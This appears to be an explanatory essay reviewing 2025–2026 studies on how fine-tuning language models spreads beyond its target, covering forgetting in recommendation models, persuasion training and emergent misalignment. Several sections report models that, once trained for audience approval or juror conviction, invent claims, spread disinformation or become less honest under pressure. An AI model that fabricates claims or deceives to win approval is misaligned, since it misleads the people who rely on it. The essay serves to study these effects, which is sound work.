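*ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and Johns Hopkins University, started with Gemma 3, a small language model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers added tokens for the codes in semantic IDs and fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. Each example listed up to 20 products that someone had reviewed, and the model had to produce the four codes for the next one. Only those codes and the markers around them counted in the loss.

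Ordinary text doesn't use the rows for the new tokens, but it uses nearly all the other weights. Verma and colleagues therefore tested the model on eight text benchmarks, including school maths, trivia and reading comprehension. The one-billion-parameter version averaged 35.72 before the training and about 15.5 afterwards, whichever of three product categories it trained on. The four-billion-parameter version fell from 57.02 to 15.56.

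An average of 15 amounts to a complete loss. The score fell to zero on trivia and some other tests that require a written answer, but a model that answered every question with product codes would also score zero there. The damage was not limited to the form of the replies, because the model also did no better than guessing or always picking the most common answer on tests that only compare the probabilities it gives to ready-made answers.

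Almost all of this happened within 2,000 training steps, or 32,000 examples. The merged rankers at Alibaba and Tencent never lost the ability to rank for a surface in this way, but they kept training on examples from every surface or task. Gemma received no text examples, so the loss did not penalize changes that ruined its text.

### A limit on how far the weights move

Verma and colleagues noticed that text scores fell as the weights moved away from their original values. Their method, ORBIT, sets a maximum distance, which they measure as the share of weights that have changed sign. When training pushes this share above a limit such as 0.7%, the program averages every weight *θ* with its original value *θ*₀:

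*θ* ← (*θ* + *θ*₀)/2

For example, a weight that started at 0.2 and is now −0.1 averages to 0.05, which restores its sign. A weight that has reached −0.3 averages to −0.05 and would need a second round, but one round always brought the total back under the limit. The rows for the new product tokens are exempt.

The table gives the average text score and the percentage of users whose next product was among the model's top ten guesses, with the limit at 0.7%.

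| Model and products | Text before | Text after, no limit | Text after, with limit | Top ten, no limit | Top ten, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, sports | 35.72 | 15.52 | 28.88 | 3.76% | 2.42% |
| 1 billion, toys | 35.72 | 15.59 | 30.98 | 6.57% | 4.40% |
| 1 billion, beauty | 35.72 | 15.69 | 30.47 | 6.06% | 3.90% |
| 4 billion, sports | 57.02 | 15.56 | 47.94 | 3.63% | 2.58% |

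The limit recovered 66% to 78% of the lost text score, but the right product appeared in the top ten 29% to 36% less often. Averaging every 2,000 steps, without measuring distance, did about as well on the larger model. Averaging only once, after training, could not recover enough of both abilities.

The runs without a limit used a learning rate that peaked at 0.02, 20 times the rate in the ORBIT runs, which probably made the forgetting worse. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the text score still fell to 15.82 in one ORBIT run at the lower rate, in which Verma and colleagues used a different measure of distance with a very loose limit.

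They tested only small models, and always trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Their benchmarks also measure only what a model can do. The eight tests could detect spillover such as a model forgetting arithmetic, but not whether the model had acquired a new aim or become more willing to deceive someone.

### Training that preserved other abilities

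Forgetting on this scale isn't inevitable. In *ReRec*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to choose one film or book out of 20 in response to a written request. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to output only the right title, with reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model wrote five responses to each request, including its reasoning, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward depended mainly on whether the model chose the right item.

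After supervised fine-tuning, the model's score fell by 15.7% on reasoning and by 80% on knowledge. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it kept its general abilities with little loss, and its reasoning score rose by 21.6%.

The 80% drop probably overstates how much knowledge the supervised model lost. The knowledge test appears to be GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four answer choices each. Even from a perfect score, an 80% drop would leave 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it had learned to reply with titles.

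The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Unlike the supervised model, the reinforcement model wrote out its reasoning during training and was penalised for departing from the original model's outputs. Its learning rate was also half as high. The supervised model forgot even though its learning rate was 2,000 times lower than the peak in Verma and colleagues' baseline. This suggests that forgetting doesn't require a very high learning rate, although rates are hard to compare between different set-ups.

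Some of the spillover was useful. A Llama model trained only on film requests chose the right book 49.4% of the time, up from 16.8% before training. Random choice would have been right 5% of the time.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation*, changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on several recommendation tasks, such as predicting the next product and translating codes into titles. A second version also trained on descriptions of products and shoppers written by a stronger language model, and a third added general reasoning problems to that mix. The table gives percentage scores on a broad exam with four choices per question (MMLU), a test of following instructions (IFEval) and school maths (GSM8K). The last column, measured after a final round of reinforcement learning, shows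 how often the model's ten best guesses included the next video game.

| Training data | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Next game in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.9 | 17.9 | 68.5 | – |
| Recommendation tasks | 27.6 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| With added descriptions | 44.6 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| With general reasoning problems too | 55.8 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 10.3 |

Training on recommendation tasks alone destroyed almost all of the model's maths ability and brought its score on the broad exam close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding general problems restored most of both and improved the recommendations, so there was no trade-off here like the one in ORBIT. Verma and colleagues had ruled out mixing in the original training data because companies rarely release it. The results from He and colleagues suggest that other general data can serve much the same purpose.

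### Training a model to win an audience

Training rewarded these models for correct forecasts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an objective closer to engagement, rewarding a model when an audience preferred its messages. They trained two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

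The model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with different personas, who commented on the versions and chose one. The simpler method trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict their comments.

The trained models' messages beat the original models' in 50.1% to 57.5% of contests. El and Zou also tested one of the trained sales models on real people, who preferred its descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

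GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Type of harm | Qwen: original | Qwen: choices | Qwen: choices and comments | Llama: original | Llama: choices | Llama: choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
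| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some falsehoods were small. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had said at least 78. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's social media posts.

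The two exceptions are Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though audiences liked them more. Under the simpler method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15, even though the pitches were hardly more popular, winning only 50.08% of contests. Harm and popularity can evidently change independently, and some of the extra harm may come from fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

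### Does the harm reach other tasks?

El and Zou trained models to write posts and then looked for harm in posts. They call the result emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues use that term only when both the prompt and the misaligned content fall outside the subject of the training. They would treat El and Zou's results as a positive control, which confirms that the training had its expected effect. *Moloch's Bargain* therefore shows that training for approval can make a model behave worse on the task it was trained for, but not whether it would behave worse on other tasks.

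*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) comes closer to answering that. Wei, Desai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models as prosecutors in trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to identify. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

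With a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutors made up about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 training steps. Wei and colleagues then tested the same models in two settings that were not part of the training: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. The models made up more claims there too after training, and the larger one made up more than twice as many.

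The training also affected the models' judgement. When Wei and colleagues showed them the evidence and asked directly, outside any argument, whether an invented claim was true, later versions of a model accepted more of these claims than earlier ones did. Making things up also spread from the courtroom to other kinds of persuasion, but the main experiments did not test less related tasks, such as writing code or giving advice with nobody to persuade.

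Two other studies measured more distant effects, but they changed the training data instead of rewarding engagement. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four language models to predict the next word, using posts from Twitter. They trained some copies on short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and others on long posts with none.

Training on popular posts did more damage than training on the control posts. Llama 3 answered 57.2% of hard school science questions correctly after the popular posts and 72.1% after the control posts, down from 77.2% before either. The popular posts also made it worse at finding information in long texts and raised its score on a test of risky responses to harmful requests. When only 20% of the mixture was popular posts, it answered 71.2% of the science questions correctly, 0.9 points below the control.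 The popular posts were also much shorter, but Xing and colleagues found popularity was a better indicator of the effect than length.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that trains its assistant on conversations with users. They collected 20,000 conversations and user feedback, and found that the assistant became less honest under pressure even when only 10% of the users were biased. Like a ranker that learns from clicks, the model takes on what its users reward, but here the effect also appeared in a separate test of honesty.

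A direct test would combine these designs by training a model to win clicks on posts, asking it for medical advice, code and answers to factual questions, and comparing it with a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen posts. The recommendation studies by Verma, Huang and He also did not test whether the models had become less honest, only whether they could still reason and follow instructions.

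### How a small update can reach every answer

The clearest case of such a spread is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found after training GPT-4o on insecure code. Other kinds of bad training data can have similar effects. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on wrong answers to maths problems and another on correct answers. On one test of honesty under pressure, the copy trained on wrong answers scored 34.3 and the other scored 56.9. However, the copy trained on wrong answers did better on another part of the same test.

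One possible explanation is that a general change can lower the loss as effectively as a specific one. A model can fit training data containing insecure code by becoming more willing to harm its user or by learning only to write insecure code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use one mechanism for many types of harm. If so, training that strengthens the mechanism for one type would also affect the others.

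Changing only a few parameters doesn't prevent this, as low-rank adapters show. An engineer who uses one freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest kind, with rank 1, the addition consists of two vectors, *a* and *b*. If *x* is the layer's input, its output becomes

*Wx* + *b*(*a*·*x*)

where *a*·*x* is a single number, the dot product of the two vectors. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,000 numbers to train.

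If *a*·*x* is 0.8 for a request for code and 0.4 for a question about marriage, any change that training on code makes to *b* shifts the layer's output for the marriage question half as far as for the code request, in the same direction. The output does not change only when *a*·*x* is exactly zero, which happens when the prompt's vector is at right angles to *a*.

Training one row of an embedding table has the same mathematical form. The vector that looks up the row's ID contains a single 1 and corresponds to *a*. Its dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with the vector for any other ID, so the update affects only that row's ID. The adapter's update also has rank 1, but it can affect nearly every prompt, and probably none of the adapter's 8,000 numbers is exclusive to one task.

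El and Zou cite Turner and colleagues' finding that rank-1 adapters can be enough to trigger emergent misalignment. El and Zou used rank-16 adapters. Verma and colleagues might have seen less forgetting if they had trained adapters instead of all the weights, but adapters wouldn't have confined the changes to recommendation.

### When shared weights keep behaviours apart

The formula also allows for narrow effects. If *a*·*x* is close to zero for a second task, an update will barely affect that task, even though both tasks use the same weights. How far a change spreads therefore depends on the model and the data. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the coding-specialised versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

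Misalignment also depends on how long training lasts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares saved copies of models from different points in training and finds that they learn the task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment altogether in 71% of cases and kept 93% of task performance on average. The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4o step by step, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the previous value instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

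Mixing in other data helps here, as it did for recommendation. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding general examples reduced misalignment on other subjects, while the model still learned the bad behaviour in the training data. The simplest version of this method made the model's answers less coherent when many general examples were added. A model that passes a standard test may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it.

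In *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), similar training data had a narrow effect in one case and a broad effect in another. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. They had generated documents about AIs in similar situations, from news articles to science fiction, for 2,671 of these questions but not for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

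| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

In each of the last two rows, the extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. Documents about misaligned AIs changed only answers about the situations they described, while documents about aligned AIs had a large effect on both sets of questions. This is probably because ordinary web text already contains many accounts of dangerous AI, so the model may have had little left to learn from more of them except details of particular situations. The presence of those accounts in web text would also explain why removing them lowered both figures.

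Wei and colleagues found that training could change their models' ability to spot invented claims almost separately from their use of misaligned tactics in court. Adding training in spotting invented claims made the models nearly perfect at it, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalising those tactics reduced them by more than half but did little to improve the models' ability to spot inventions. Both behaviours concerned the same trials and used the same weights, and training for persuasion alone had made both worse.
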